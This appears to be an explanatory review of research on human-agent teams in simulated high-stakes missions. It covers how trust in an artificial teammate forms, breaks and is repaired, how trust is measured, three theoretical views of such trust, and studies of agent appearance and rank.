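# Human-agent teams in simulated high-stakes missions: how trust is built, broken and repaired

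## What a human-agent team is and how dangerous missions are simulated

A human-agent team consists of at least one person and at least one robot or program that depend on each other to reach a shared goal. Much of the interest in such teams comes from armed forces and rescue services, because a machine can scout or keep watch where people would be in danger. The people who work with the machine have to decide how much to trust it, and researchers study that decision mostly in simulated missions.

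In *Trust repair in human-agent teams*, Kox, Kerstholt and colleagues (2021) had 66 people, most of them students at the University of Twente in the Netherlands, play one of these missions. The player is low on ammunition and has to get back to a base camp on top of a mountain, accompanied by a virtual robot. At three points on the route, a computerised voice announces whether the robot has detected enemies and recommends either taking shelter or moving on. The first recommendation, to take shelter, is correct. At the second point, the robot detects nothing and recommends moving forward, but the player then runs into an armed enemy, who keeps shouting while the edges of the screen turn red. The researchers asked participants at intervals what they thought of the robot.

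### Agents, teams and trust

Kox and colleagues use "agent" to mean an artificial entity that observes its environment, acts on it autonomously, and can communicate and collaborate with others, including people. An agent doesn't need a body. Researchers also use the terms "human-autonomy team", "human-AI team" and "human-machine team" to mean roughly the same thing as "human-agent team".

The line between a tool and a teammate is less settled. *Human–Autonomy Teaming* (Lyons, Sycara and colleagues, 2021) compares a pilot's autopilot with an autonomous drone that replaces the pilot's wingman. The pilot's life depends on both, but the autopilot performs a rigid function that the pilot can easily check, and the pilot treats it as part of the plane's controls. With the drone, the pilot has to give up control and trust it to help when needed.

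*Human–Autonomy Teaming* (Schelble, Barron and colleagues, 2020), a review of the early experiments, turns this intuition into a rule. Later papers cite the review as O'Neill and colleagues (2022). It uses an older ten-step scale of automation, on which step 1 is manual control and step 10 is a computer that ignores the human. A machine counts as a team member only at step 5 or above. At step 5, it proposes an action on its own and carries it out once a person approves. It must also have a distinct role that the people on the team recognise. A program that only narrows down a list of options does not qualify, although experiments with such programs are still relevant to how people weigh a machine's advice.

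Both definitions require interdependence, meaning that the result of one member's work depends on what the others do. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) borrows four levels of interdependence from the psychology of human teams. In pooled work, each member contributes separately and nobody needs to interact, as in a call centre. Sequential work passes from one member to the next, as on an assembly line. Reciprocal work goes back and forth between two members at a time, and in intensive work all members interact as a unit. The mountain patrol is arguably close to sequential, because the robot sends a message, the player acts on it, and very little goes back to the robot. A crew that has to agree on a drone's altitude needs more exchange between its members.

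Trust is a person's willingness to be vulnerable to an agent's decisions or advice in an uncertain situation. If nothing can go wrong, or if the person knows exactly what the machine will do, trust isn't needed. In *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021) distinguish trust from perceived trustworthiness, which people often confuse with it. Perceived trustworthiness is a judgement about the partner that comes before trust. It covers ability (skill), benevolence (whether the partner's motives align with one's own interests) and integrity (whether the partner follows acceptable principles). Ability is easier to apply to machines than benevolence and integrity, and some researchers replace those two with questions about how the machine works and why its makers built it.

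Reliance is also related to trust, but it refers to what a person actually does, such as following advice or handing over a task. People can rely on a machine they don't trust much. Suppose an operator is supervising four drones, and the planning software proposes a new route for one of them. On a questionnaire, she would rate her trust in the software at 3 out of 7. But two of the other drones need her attention, she has no time to check the map, and she would rate her own chance of finding a better route at 2 out of 7. So she accepts the route, relying completely on the software despite her low trust in it. Kohn and colleagues describe two reasons this can happen. People tend to rely on a machine when their trust in it exceeds their confidence in themselves, and busy people may rely on it because they have no attention to spare. Lyons and colleagues cite an experiment that also found a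 gap between trust and reliance, in which a path planner proposed re-routing a drone. When participants could see the planner's reasons, they complied twice as often, and an earlier correlation between their trust and their compliance disappeared.

### How trust forms, breaks and recovers

Trust is calibrated when it matches what the agent can do, so more trust is not always better. If the patrol robot detected nine enemies out of ten, a player who usually followed it but still looked around before crossing open ground would be close to calibrated. A player who never looked would be showing overtrust and would walk into the enemy the robot missed. One who ignored every warning would be showing undertrust and would lose the benefit of the nine detections. A questionnaire score of 5 out of 7 can't be compared directly with a detection rate of 90%, so researchers usually infer poor calibration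 from behaviour, such as following wrong advice or rejecting right advice.

Trust also changes during a mission. Before a person has any experience with the agent, their trust in it depends mostly on their general readiness to trust machines, which varies from person to person. Then the person takes a risk on the agent, and the outcome, good or bad, changes their judgement of its ability, benevolence and integrity, which in turn affects their next decision. Kohn and colleagues take this loop from a 1995 model of trust between people in organisations. It explains why measuring trust only once, at the end of a session, provides so little information.

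Experimenters usually divide the loop into formation, violation and repair. In the formation phase, the agent performs well and trust settles at some level. A trust violation is an event that lowers trust, such as the missed enemy on the mountain path. Trust repair is anything the agent says or does afterwards to restore trust, such as apologizing or explaining the error. The three pieces of advice in the patrol follow this plan: the first is correct, the second is wrong, and the third comes after the attempted repair, so the experimenters can see whether the player is still willing to listen. A fall in trust after the error may be reasonable, because a robot that misses enemies may deserve less trust than it had at the start.

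### Four kinds of simulated mission

Simulations differ in what people have to do in them, and this affects what researchers can learn from the results. Asiala, McCarthy and Huang (2023), in *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams*, compare them by how interdependent the team members are, how closely the task resembles the real work, and how sophisticated an agent the software can support. They add that a task can resemble the real work in more than one way. A simulator that looks nothing like a command post can still make people divide their attention and handle a flood of information as they would in a real one.

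Game-like patrols pair one person on foot with one agent, usually a scout. The player sees through a soldier's eyes and must repeatedly decide whether to believe the agent's reports about things out of sight. The format is appealing because the agent's errors have immediate, unpleasant consequences. The danger is only apparent. In the 2021 patrol, the enemy could not kill the player and the player's ammunition never ran out, but nobody told the players this.

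The best-known drone crew simulation imitates the ground control station of the United States Air Force's Predator drone. The O'Neill review found it in 18 of 76 articles. A pilot, a navigator and a photographer must photograph a series of ground targets. The navigator sends the pilot information about the next target, the pilot and photographer agree on an altitude and airspeed that suit the camera settings, and the photographer reports whether the picture is good enough. When an agent fills one of these roles, the other two members cannot photograph any target successfully without it. In a second popular simulation, which appeared in 15 of the articles, one person supervises a convoy of unmanned vehicles with a program called RoboLeader. The program keeps the vehicles spaced, suggests route changes and makes them when the person agrees.

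Simulated search and rescue missions are often set in the computer game *Minecraft*. A research programme called ASIST (Artificial Social Intelligence for Successful Teams) built several of these tasks, and Asiala and colleagues describe the best documented one. Three players search a collapsed building in two missions of 17 minutes each. The Medic stabilises victims, the Engineer clears rubble and frees trapped teammates, and the Transporter is the fastest at carrying victims to the right safe zone. Each player also has information that the others lack. Only the Engineer, for instance, knows which rooms are likely to collapse. A lightly or moderately injured victim is worth 10 points. A critically injured one is worth 50, but the Medic cannot wake that victim without a second player in the room. The experimenters can also bring down more of the building halfway through or cut the signal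 that feeds the players' maps.

The agent in this task watches the team and sends advice on how to work together, but doesn't carry anyone itself. The players have to decide whether to let an outsider change their plans. The programme recorded 113 teams, which did not all have the same kind of advisor. *TRIBE* (2026), which uses transcripts of the teams' conversations to predict how well they perform, lists six AI advisors from different universities and companies, each with its own logic for when to step in. Other teams had a human advisor or none. The data became public in 2022, so even an analysis from August 2026 describes how people dealt with advisors from 2022 or earlier.

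Some researchers have also tried to replace the human players. *VirtLab* (2025) used copies of GPT-4o mini, a small language model from OpenAI, to play Medic, Engineer and Transporter, with high trust in their teammates in ten runs and low trust in another ten. The copies expressed agreement 370% more often than the human teams and acknowledged messages 99% less often. On this evidence, such a model is a poor substitute for human participants, at least in studies of how teammates respond to one another.

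Target identification is the simplest format. A person looks at an image, an automated aid indicates whether it contains a threat, and the person decides whether it does. In *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, participants looked at X-rays of hand luggage and answered "Bag OK" or "Bag not OK". Participants in this format have no route to plan and no teammate to talk to, but experimenters get many decisions from each of them and know the correct answer to every one.

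### The person behind the agent

In many of these experiments, the agent's autonomy is partly or wholly faked. Participants in the mountain simulation believed the robot was operating on its own, but an experimenter was controlling it from the next room. Researchers call this the Wizard of Oz method, after the man behind the curtain in the story.

A hidden operator lets experimenters study a kind of teammate that engineers have not yet built, and pass on what they learn before the design is final. The operator also makes the same mistake at the same bend in the path for every player, whereas a real detection system would miss different enemies for different players, or none at all. Any later difference between groups of players must then come from what the experimenters varied or from chance.

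An experiment in which a hidden person plays the agent using fixed lines measures only how people respond to something they take for an autonomous machine. It doesn't show how often a real machine would err, and the fixed lines leave out most of what a present-day system could say in reply to a question. A script played back by software has the same limitation. It therefore matters for every result on trust whether the agent was a script, a hidden person or a working program.

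### Reading the numbers

Most of the numbers in this field come from questionnaires. Participants rate their agreement with statements, typically from 1 to 7, and the researchers average the answers. Kox and colleagues used 11 items covering competence ("My buddy has a lot of knowledge on navigating through this environment"), benevolence ("My buddy puts my interests first") and integrity ("My buddy is honest"). These items measure perceived trustworthiness, although the researchers report it as trust, which is common. The most widely used published scale, the Checklist for Trust between People and Automation, has 12 items, some of which ask about distrust. Other researchers use a single item. In the missile-defence game of *Inferring Trust From Users' Behaviours*, players rated the sentence "I can trust the agent" from 1 to 11 after every round.

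When researchers ask about trust matters as much as how they word the questions. A long questionnaire interrupts the mission, so researchers tend to keep it for the breaks or the end. Short questionnaires, given repeatedly, show trust falling and recovering. On a scale from 1 to 7, a one-point drop is a sixth of the range, which is large for an average. Scores from different questionnaires do not share a unit, and Kohn and colleagues found that scales researchers had made up for their own study were more common than any single published scale. Comparing earlier and later answers, or groups that met different agents, within one experiment is therefore much more useful than comparing scores across papers. When researchers call such a difference significant, they normally mean that chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time.

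Acceptance of advice is a stated intention, which falls between an attitude and an action. After each recommendation on the mountain, the game paused and players rated the probability that they would follow it, from "very low" to "very high". They were told to regard this answer as their decision, but they did not have to take shelter when the game resumed. The paper describes a six-point scale but reports an average of 6.09, so the changes from one moment to the next are safer to use than the absolute values.

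The remaining source of data is people's behaviour. In the missile game, the software logged how long the player and the agent each controlled the crosshair. Other experiments count how often people take over from the agent or double-check its work, sometimes with a time penalty for checking. When an aid gives advice about targets, researchers usually calculate two percentages. Compliance is the share of the aid's alarms on which the person also reports a threat. If the aid flags 40 bags and the screener reports a threat in 30 of them, compliance is 75%. Reliance, in a narrower sense than the general one, is the share of the aid's all-clears that the person accepts. If the aid clears 60 bags and the screener passes 57 of them, reliance is 95%.

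Such percentages include every case in which the person would have reached the same verdict alone. Some experimenters therefore ask for a judgement first, then show the recommendation, and count only the cases where the two disagree. *Measuring trust* treats behaviour as a proxy for trust, an attitude that stands between a person's beliefs and actions. Questionnaires and behaviour in a game also may not predict conduct in real danger.

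### What researchers have studied so far

The O'Neill review describes the field before language models entered it. Its search ended in May 2020 and found 76 articles that met its definition. The review excluded experiments with physical robots, on the reasoning that a body might change how people respond. All 76 articles used simulations, although field studies would have qualified, and 57 had a military or emergency setting. Sixty-five articles had a single agent, which worked with a single person in 45 of them. Only one article had several people and several agents on the same team. People and agents mostly communicated by typed chat. All-human teams almost always outperformed mixed ones, apparently in part because people shared information before anyone asked for it.

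*From testbeds to high-stakes work* (Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) is a later, broader survey of 104 studies of human-AI teams published between 2015 and August 2025. Performance was the most common main subject, with 24 studies, followed by trust with 15. Aviation and defence accounted for 12% of the studies and emergency response for 11%. Kargarnovin and colleagues see a shift since 2020 towards applied settings with higher stakes. These labels describe a study's setting or intended use, so the participants in a "defence" experiment can be students working at computers.

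Larger teams remain rare. Hyesun Chung, Xi Jessie Yang and their colleagues sorted 103 simulated tasks from 235 studies. According to Michigan Engineering's *A common language to describe and assess human-agent teams* (2025), 56.3% of the tasks paired one person with one agent, and eight tasks had many people and many agents. In the O'Neill review, pairs had made up 59% of the articles. One review counts tasks and the other counts articles, but the figures give little sign that the field has moved away from pairs. The evidence on larger teams is mixed. Yu, Cui and colleagues (2025) report in *A Systematic Literature Review on Human-Agent Teaming with Insights into Multi-Agent Interactions* that teams with several agents divide tasks and absorb high-stakes disruption better, whereas teams with a single agent work together less smoothly than all-human ones. Trust is still a weak point in the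 multi-agent teams.

Hughes and Habli found 57 experimental papers that call their subject human-AI teaming, four of which involved no AI. The other 53 covered five types of team, each with a different combination of interdependence, roles, leadership and communication. They doubt that findings carry over from one type to another. If they are right, a result about a lone player and a robot scout cannot simply be applied to a drone crew, even when both papers measure trust with the same questionnaire.

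## Three views of trust in an artificial teammate

Suppose the robot on the mountain patrol misses an enemy and its computerised voice then says "I am sorry". Researchers who regard an agent as a social partner expect the player to trust it more than if it had said nothing. Others regard the agent as an instrument and think the apology should make no difference, because the robot is just as likely to miss the next enemy. A third group would look beyond the player and the robot and ask whether the rest of the patrol heard about the miss, who told them, and whether anyone could order the robot to scan again.

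These researchers disagree about what trust is as well as about apologies, and their views of trust shape how they design their experiments. Few hold any of these views in a pure form.

### The agent as a social partner

In the 1990s, Clifford Nass and his colleagues at Stanford University began to repeat experiments from social psychology with a computer in place of one of the people. They claim that people apply the same social rules to computers as to each other, an idea they call "computers are social actors". In one study, people rated a computer's performance more kindly when that same computer asked for the rating than when a different computer did. In *The Media Equation*, Reeves and Nass report this politeness and other social habits, such as treating a computer with a female voice differently from one with a male voice. They argue that people respond this way because the human brain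 has not evolved quickly enough to keep up with such technology.

In *Machines and Mindlessness*, Nass and Moon (2000) argue that people apply social rules to computers "mindlessly", even though they know a computer isn't a person. Someone can therefore be polite to a machine while believing that it has no feelings to hurt.

*Can computers be teammates?* (Nass, Fogg and Moon, 1996) is the study most directly about teams. Fifty-six undergraduates ranked 12 objects by their importance for surviving in a desert, exchanged comments with a computer about each object, and then ranked the objects again. The computer ran a simple script that showed everyone the same comments. The script also derived its ranking from the student's by a fixed rule, moving the student's second object to fifth, for instance, so that its ranking differed equally from every student's. The experimenters told half of the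 students that they would receive the same evaluation as the computer, and the other half that only their own work would count. Students who expected to share the computer's evaluation felt more like part of a team, thought its comments were better and friendlier, and moved their final rankings closer to the computer's. Telling students that they and the computer were both on the "blue team" had no detectable effect.

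Nass and colleagues conclude that it is surprisingly easy to make people feel that they are on a team with a computer. Some of the students' conformity may have been prudent, since people who share an evaluation have a reason to agree, but prudence doesn't explain why they found the same comments friendlier. The result could also be read as a warning about overtrust, because the students gave the script's opinions more weight although the opinions were no better.

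Machines have since taken on work that people used to do for each other, which strengthens the case for this view. Lyons and colleagues argue that close cooperation with a machine draws on patterns of behaviour that evolved when humans foraged and fought in groups. A pilot with a drone for a wingman, for instance, wants to know whether the two of them understand the threats in the same way, as he would with a human comrade. But they do not assume that more autonomous machines always seem more human. Paro, a companion robot shaped like a baby seal, has no autonomy but can draw strong social responses, while a warehouse cart that chooses its own goals and plans its own routes may draw none.

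Kox, Hennekens and colleagues argue in *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (2025) that benevolence and integrity matter in a machine because agents increasingly make choices as well as assessments. If a scout only reports enemies, the player can judge it by whether its reports are true. If it also picks the route, it has to trade the player's safety against the speed of the mission, so it could detect every enemy and still lead the player down the more dangerous path. Their own example is a security robot that patrols a car park to prevent break-ins. However well it performs, people may distrust its purpose because it intrudes on their privacy. They accept that a robot has no intentions and that its priorities come from its developers, but argue that people can still lose trust in the robot over those priorities.

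Kox and colleagues (2021) list six things that an apology can contain: an expression of regret, an explanation, an acknowledgement of responsibility, an offer of repair, a promise that it won't happen again, and a request for forgiveness. Only the explanation deals with why the error happened. An expression of regret shows that the person apologizing knows they have let someone down. If players treat the robot as a partner, hearing regret should reassure them that it is still on their side. Kox and colleagues add that people in complex or dangerous situations may have too little attention left for careful reasoning, and that feelings then guide what they do. If so, an agent's manner could matter more in an emergency than in an office.

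The main difficulty for the social-partner view is that people don't treat machines exactly as they treat each other. Kox and colleagues cite research suggesting that people expect machines to be almost infallible, and so lose more trust after a machine's error than after a person's. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes an experiment in which participants ran a semi-automatic pasteurisation plant. Some could hand control of a pump to an automatic controller, and others to what they thought was another operator, which was really the same controller. Trust dropped quickly in both groups when the controller's performance declined. But participants were more likely to delegate to the supposed human if they thought they seemed untrustworthy themselves, and this had no influence on delegation to the machine. One possible reason is that people feel they share responsibility with a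 human colleague but bear it alone with a machine.

A defender of the view can instead claim only that people apply some social rules to machines, though not always the same ones or with the same force. This weaker claim is more plausible but harder to test, because almost any reaction to an agent would be consistent with it. Its defenders need to specify in advance which social rules people apply to machines.

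### The agent as an instrument

Lee and See begin with cases in which people trusted machines too much or too little. Pilots failed to take over from an autopilot as it crashed their Airbus A320. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* didn't intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and put the benefits of automation at risk. Because the pilots and the ship's crew trusted automation too much, while the mill operators trusted it too little, a designer who only tries to increase trust will make some of these failures worse. Lee and See advise, "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust".

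Lee and See set three standards for trust: calibration, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. If a scout's detection rate drops from 95% to 60% and a player's trust only moves from 5.5 to 5.2 out of 7, resolution is poor. Specificity is whether a person trusts the right part of the machine at the right time. A player with specific trust might rely on the scout's warnings but not on its choice of route, or on its camera by day but not at night. People seem able to make such distinctions. In experiments that Lee and See review, a fault in one automatic controller did not lower trust in similar controllers that worked independently of it.

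Lee and See replace ability, integrity and benevolence with performance (what the automation does), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). The change matters most for benevolence because, although a machine can't be loyal, an operator can find out whether she is using it for the job its designers intended.

Friendliness is a risk on this account because it can raise trust without any change in capability. In examples from Lee and See's review, cool colours and a balanced layout made people trust a website more, and more realistic images made people rely more on a system that pointed out possible targets. A conversational voice might lead people to credit a machine with human qualities and expect too much of it. Lee and See don't rule out such surface features, but they want designers to check carefully how the features affect trust. Kox and colleagues are much more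 sympathetic to social agents, but they also warn that a person may base trust on traits they have read into the agent rather than on their experience with it.

Experience alone may not be enough either. *Trusted Autonomy and Cognitive Cyber Symbiosis* summarises experiments by Mary Dzindolet and her colleagues in which people who had never used an automated aid tended to assume it was trustworthy. After working with it, they tended to stop using it, even when it outperformed them. The problem disappeared when the experimenters continuously showed participants how the aid's performance compared with their own. This apparently gave people a more accurate picture of the aid's record than their own impressions had.

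### One more failure, in numbers

Bayesian statistics, a set of rules for revising beliefs when new evidence comes in, provides an exact version of trust that follows the record. Lee and See do not do this calculation themselves. Let *p* be the probability that the scout's next piece of advice is right. The player doesn't know *p*, but has a starting belief about it, and can express the strength of that belief as a number of past cases: *s* successes and *f* failures. In technical terms, the belief is a beta distribution with parameters *s* and *f*. Its average, which serves as the player's estimate of the scout's reliability, is

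*s* / (*s* + *f*).

Each new success adds one to *s*, and each new failure adds one to *f*.

Suppose the player's starting belief is equivalent to having seen ten successes and one failure. Estimated reliability is then 10/11, or about 0.91. If the scout then misses an enemy, the estimate falls to 10/12, or about 0.83. The scout must get the next ten pieces of advice right to bring the estimate back to 0.91 (20/22). People often say that trust is easier to lose than to regain, and for a fairly reliable agent the arithmetic produces that pattern even if the player has no emotional reaction to the error. A longer record makes each error matter less. A player whose belief is equivalent to 100 successes and 10 failures also starts at 0.91, but one more failure lowers the estimate only to 100/111, or 0.90.

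Now let the agent explain the miss: its camera can't see through fog, and there was fog on that stretch of the path. If the player believes this, the failure no longer belongs in the general record. On clear ground the estimate stays at 10/11. For fog, the player has no experience to go on and might start with a belief worth one success and one failure, which the miss turns into one success and two failures, or 1/3. If fog covers 5% of the remaining route, overall reliability is

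0.95 × 10/11 + 0.05 × 1/3 ≈ 0.88.

The trust estimate has fallen from 0.91 to 0.88 instead of 0.83. The player has also learned when to ignore the scout, which is more useful than the few points of trust.

The explanation helps only because fog is rare. If fog covered half the route, the same calculation would give 0.62, and the player should trust the scout less after a truthful explanation than after none. A vague excuse that fits any error shouldn't help either, since the player can't learn from it which future advice to doubt. Lee and See report findings in line with this reasoning. A small fault with unpredictable results damaged trust more than a large but constant one, and people kept relying on faulty automation if they knew about the fault beforehand.

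A bare "I am sorry" works differently. Imagine that the player is deciding between two possibilities, that the scout is a good detector and that it is a poor one. Bayes' rule gives the odds after hearing a message:

new odds of good to poor = old odds × (probability of the message from a good scout / probability of the message from a poor scout).

If the designers programmed the scout to apologize after every miss, a good scout and a poor one are equally certain to apologize once they have missed an enemy. The ratio of those two probabilities is 1, so the apology doesn't change the odds that the scout is good. The player has already seen the enemy, so they don't learn of the error from the apology either.

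That conclusion depends on what triggers the apology. If the voice said "I am sorry" only after the software had found and corrected the fault, the apology would be good evidence that the software would perform better in future. Apologies between people may often work this way, because someone who admits a mistake is more likely to be careful next time. Responding to an apology could then be a sensible habit that misleads people when the apology is scripted.

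A harmful choice requires a separate calculation. Suppose the scout detects the enemy and leads the player past it anyway, because its designers ranked speed above safety. Its detection record is intact, but the same ranking will apply whenever speed and safety conflict. The player should therefore expect similar choices in those situations and keep relying on the scout's detections in others. The player should revise that expectation if the ranking changes, but not because the scout expresses regret.

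High stakes should not change the player's estimate of the scout's reliability, but they raise the reliability that the player needs before acting on an all-clear. Suppose waiting does one unit of harm and walking into an ambush does *C* units. Acting on the all-clear is worthwhile if the probability that it is wrong times *C* is less than one. Before the miss that probability is 1/11, so the player should move on if an ambush would be less than 11 times as bad as waiting. After the miss it is 1/6, and the limit drops to six. If an ambush would be 100 times as bad, the player should wait in both cases, even though trust was 0.91 before the miss.

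*Heterogeneous human–robot task allocation based on artificial trust* (2022) builds a similar idea into software that divides work between people and robots. The software uses the successes and failures of each person or robot to estimate what they can do, then compares this with what a new task requires.

The calculation has clear limits as a description of people. It treats the scout's reliability as fixed, so the order of successes and failures makes no difference. But according to Lee and See, when a machine starts badly, people continue to trust it less even after it has improved. They suggest that people avoid a machine they distrust and so never see it improve. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report by an expert committee in the United States, mentions another pattern that the calculation doesn't predict. After a highly reliable machine fails, people's trust can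 split into two clusters, and differences in their general readiness to trust don't explain the split well.

Lee and See think calculations based on evidence are useful for working out how much trust is justified, but that people calculate less than this approach implies. They regard trust as ultimately a feeling, which reasoning and rules of thumb influence. Their standard for good trust is based on the agent's capability, but their account of how people come to trust it leaves plenty of room for social responses.

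### Trust as a property of the team's interaction

The third view grew out of research on how teams think. Psychologists traditionally explained a team's decisions by what its members know and how that knowledge is distributed among them. In Nancy Cooke's theory of interactive team cognition, described in *Team Cognition as Interaction*, a team's thinking takes place in its members' interactions. It is an activity in a particular context, and researchers have to measure it at the level of the team.

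The drone crew's navigator, pilot and photographer could all get full marks in a test on their own jobs and still fail to get a photograph, because the navigator sent the target's details after the aircraft had passed it. A log of who sent which message and when would show that the details came too late, but the test would not.

Huang, Cooke and colleagues (2020), in *Distributed dynamic team trust in human, artificial intelligence, and robot teaming*, apply this approach to trust. They argue that a person's trust in an agent affects both that person's trust in their human colleagues and those colleagues' trust in the agent, and that trust between people also affects trust in the agent. They criticise traditional measures because most cover only one user's trust in one agent and most are static. Their alternative covers everyone with a stake in the team and follows their trust over time.

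In a hypothetical mission, three players search a collapsed building with an artificial adviser. The agent wrongly tells the Engineer that a corridor is stable, and she loses three minutes. If she tells no one, the Medic will keep following the agent's advice. If she says over the radio that the agent is useless, the Medic may stop following it without having seen it make a mistake. But if the agent has been right five times in a row for the Medic, the Medic may start to doubt the Engineer instead. A questionnaire about the agent, given only to the Engineer, would record her loss of trust but not whether the Medic's trust in either of them had changed.

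Some older evidence suggests that trust spreads in this way. Lee and See describe an experiment in which false alarms made people slower to respond to warnings, but gossip that understated how often false alarms occurred counteracted the effect. The National Academies committee thinks that reputation and gossip may become more important as agents gain autonomy. *Addressing the Spread of Trust and Distrust in Distributed Human-AI Teaming Constellations* extends the question to whether an artificial teammate changes people's trust in one another.

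Trust depends on the content of the messages as well as their route. *When misunderstanding meets artificial intelligence* (2025) argues that leaving information out does limited harm to trust within a team because the gap is usually easy to notice and correct, but that an ambiguous message does more harm because it can make the receiver doubt the sender's competence or intentions. If that is right, teammates could trust one agent more than another with the same detection rate because its warnings are clearer.

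The National Academies committee also gives reasons to think that calibrated trust is not enough for good teamwork. One is that people and machines can make the same errors. Suppose a screener and an automated aid each find nine out of ten weapons. If both miss the same one, even perfectly calibrated trust can't raise the total above nine. If they miss different ones, a screener who knew exactly when to defer to the aid could find all ten. The value of calibration therefore depends on how well the partners' abilities complement each other. The committee adds that relying on a machine that does a task worse than a person would can make sense if it frees the person for something more important.

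The other reason is that trust also depends on whether teammates share a goal. An agent may have information about the wider battlefield that the soldier beside it lacks, and may act on it in a way that looks wrong to the soldier. The soldier then distrusts the agent even though it is performing well. More evidence of its accuracy would not resolve this, because the soldier is unsure whether the two of them are still trying to do the same thing. The committee therefore recommends research on directability, the ability of team members to influence one another's behaviour. It also proposes measuring cooperation in addition to whether people follow advice, for example whether a team member helps another even when this sets back their own work.

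Critics can fairly ask what the interaction view adds, since someone who thinks of the agent as an instrument can also count a colleague's report as evidence, give it less weight than first-hand experience, and update their trust as before. To show that the view adds something, researchers would have to find that the pattern of communication predicts trust better than the sum of what each member has seen and heard. When Huang, Cooke and colleagues published their proposal, it was a framework with suggestions for measurement, and the committee's own diagram of trust still showed only two partners. Lee and See had already noted in 2004 that research had not yet considered how trust develops in groups that share responsibility for automation. Members of such a group also need what Lee and See call meta trust, or trust that the others' trust in the machine is appropriate.

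### Combining the views and telling them apart

The three views partly answer different questions. The social-partner view mainly describes how people respond to agents, the instrument view mainly sets a standard for how they should respond, and the interaction view mainly concerns where researchers should look. So people may trust an agent more after it apologizes, even though they shouldn't, and what happens next may depend on whom they tell. An experiment in which an apology raises trust scores on a questionnaire would support the social-partner view as a description, but it would not show that the extra trust was justified. To show that, researchers would need to find that people followed the agent more often when it was right without also following it more often when it was wrong.

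Many researchers combine the views. Kox and colleagues want agents to have social skills, but also want trust to match what the agents can do. In the studies Kargarnovin and colleagues reviewed, trust depended on the behaviour people observed in an agent and on social influences, including how trust moved through the team. Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, include capability, predictability and integrity in their definition of trust, adopt the team-wide perspective of Huang and colleagues, and aim to keep trust at the level the task needs.

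The views are easiest to test against each other if we assume that a person holds only one of them. The table shows what someone holding each view should expect.

| Situation | Agent as social partner | Agent as instrument | Trust as team interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building trust | Concern, honesty and a sense of shared fate raise trust, even if the advice gets no better. | Trust rises with a good record and with knowledge of how the agent works. Friendliness should add nothing. | Trust grows as members exchange useful information on time and hear about each other's experience with the agent. |
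| An error | The partner has let the person down. How far trust falls depends partly on the agent's manner. | Trust falls by as much as the error reveals about future performance, and falls less after a long good record. | Trust may fall in one member or in all of them, depending on who hears of the error and how the team copes. |
| An apology | Regret restores some trust, and an explanation helps further. | Bare regret changes nothing. A credible explanation helps if it confines the error to rare conditions. | The effect depends on when the apology comes, who hears it and whether the team then works together better. |
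| A harmful choice | The choice damages belief in the agent's benevolence and integrity, which is harder to repair than belief in its skill. | Trust falls wherever the same priorities will apply again, and recovers only if they change. | Trust depends on whether members can question the choice, redirect the agent and agree on goals again. |
| Advice under grave stakes | People give more weight to whether the agent seems to care and share their values. | The estimate of reliability stays the same, but people demand a higher one before they follow the advice. | People look to their teammates' reactions and to whether they can challenge the advice in time. |

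## What builds trust before anything goes wrong

A person can judge a new agent by its record, its manner, or what others have said about it. On a real mission these often occur together, since the robot with the best detector may also have a reassuring voice and the army's endorsement. Experimenters separate them by varying one while keeping others fixed.

Of the factors that might build trust early, an agent's performance has the strongest evidence. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) cites an analysis by Patton and Wickens that pooled earlier experiments on automated aids. Changing an aid's reliability affected people's trust in it more than twice as much as their reliance on it. The people who trusted an aid most were not consistently the ones who relied on it most. A fair test of whether an agent's manner or reputation builds trust therefore needs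 agents that perform equally well, and should record people's behavior as well as the trust they report.

### A face, a greeting and a rank

Gall and Stanton (2024), in *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming*, ran such a test with 31 Australian adults recruited through Facebook. In a simplified air traffic control game, players guided aircraft to a landing strip while avoiding collisions and a zone of enemy fire. Software drew suggested routes over the aircraft, and players could accept, reject or ignore a suggestion, or steer by hand. Each player completed 24 missions of up to 40 seconds.

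Every player held a two-star rank and worked with six agents in turn. Three agents had a man's face, an army-green shirt marked "AI" and a synthetic voice that greeted the player before the mission. The other three looked like machines and stayed silent. Each set had a one-star, a two-star and a three-star agent. All six were the same program, with 10% false positives and 10% false negatives, and none was visible while the aircraft were flying.

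Players accepted 1,688 of 8,195 recommendations, or about 21%. Gall and Stanton call this trust, although in the terms used here it is reliance. The odds of acceptance were 0.68 times as high for machine-like agents as for human-like ones. For example, if players accepted 25% of recommendations from human-like agents, they would accept about 18% from machine-like ones.

The odds of acceptance were 1.56 times as high for one-star agents as for three-star agents, the opposite of what Gall and Stanton expected. That difference would raise an acceptance rate of 20% to 28%. They had reasoned that soldiers tend to trust superiors, and that players would extend this trust to an agent with a human face but not to a machine. Among the machines, too, three-star agents did worst. Gall and Stanton suggest that the players, who scored low on a questionnaire about deference to authority, disliked taking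 orders, but they had no deferential group for comparison.

Overall, players were no more or less likely to accept advice about a jet full of passengers than about a drone full of supplies. The scoring may explain this, because 23 passengers and 23 kilograms of supplies were both worth 23 points. Acceptance fell sharply in harder missions, where players had up to eight aircraft instead of four and the odds of accepting advice were 0.43 times those in easy missions. Players may have lacked time rather than trust, because the analysis counted an ignored suggestion as distrust, and a player with eight aircraft and 40 seconds may not have had time to click on it.

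After each mission, players rated from 1 to 7 how much their partner was to blame for the team's errors. They blamed the three-star human-like agent 0.62 points more than the one-star human-like agent, and 0.92 points more in hard missions. In hard missions they also blamed the one-star agent 0.73 points less if it had a face. Gall and Stanton conclude that people accept more of the blame themselves when their artificial partner is human-like and junior. That goes beyond the data, because both questions were about the partner, and a player who blamed the agent less could have blamed bad luck rather than themselves.

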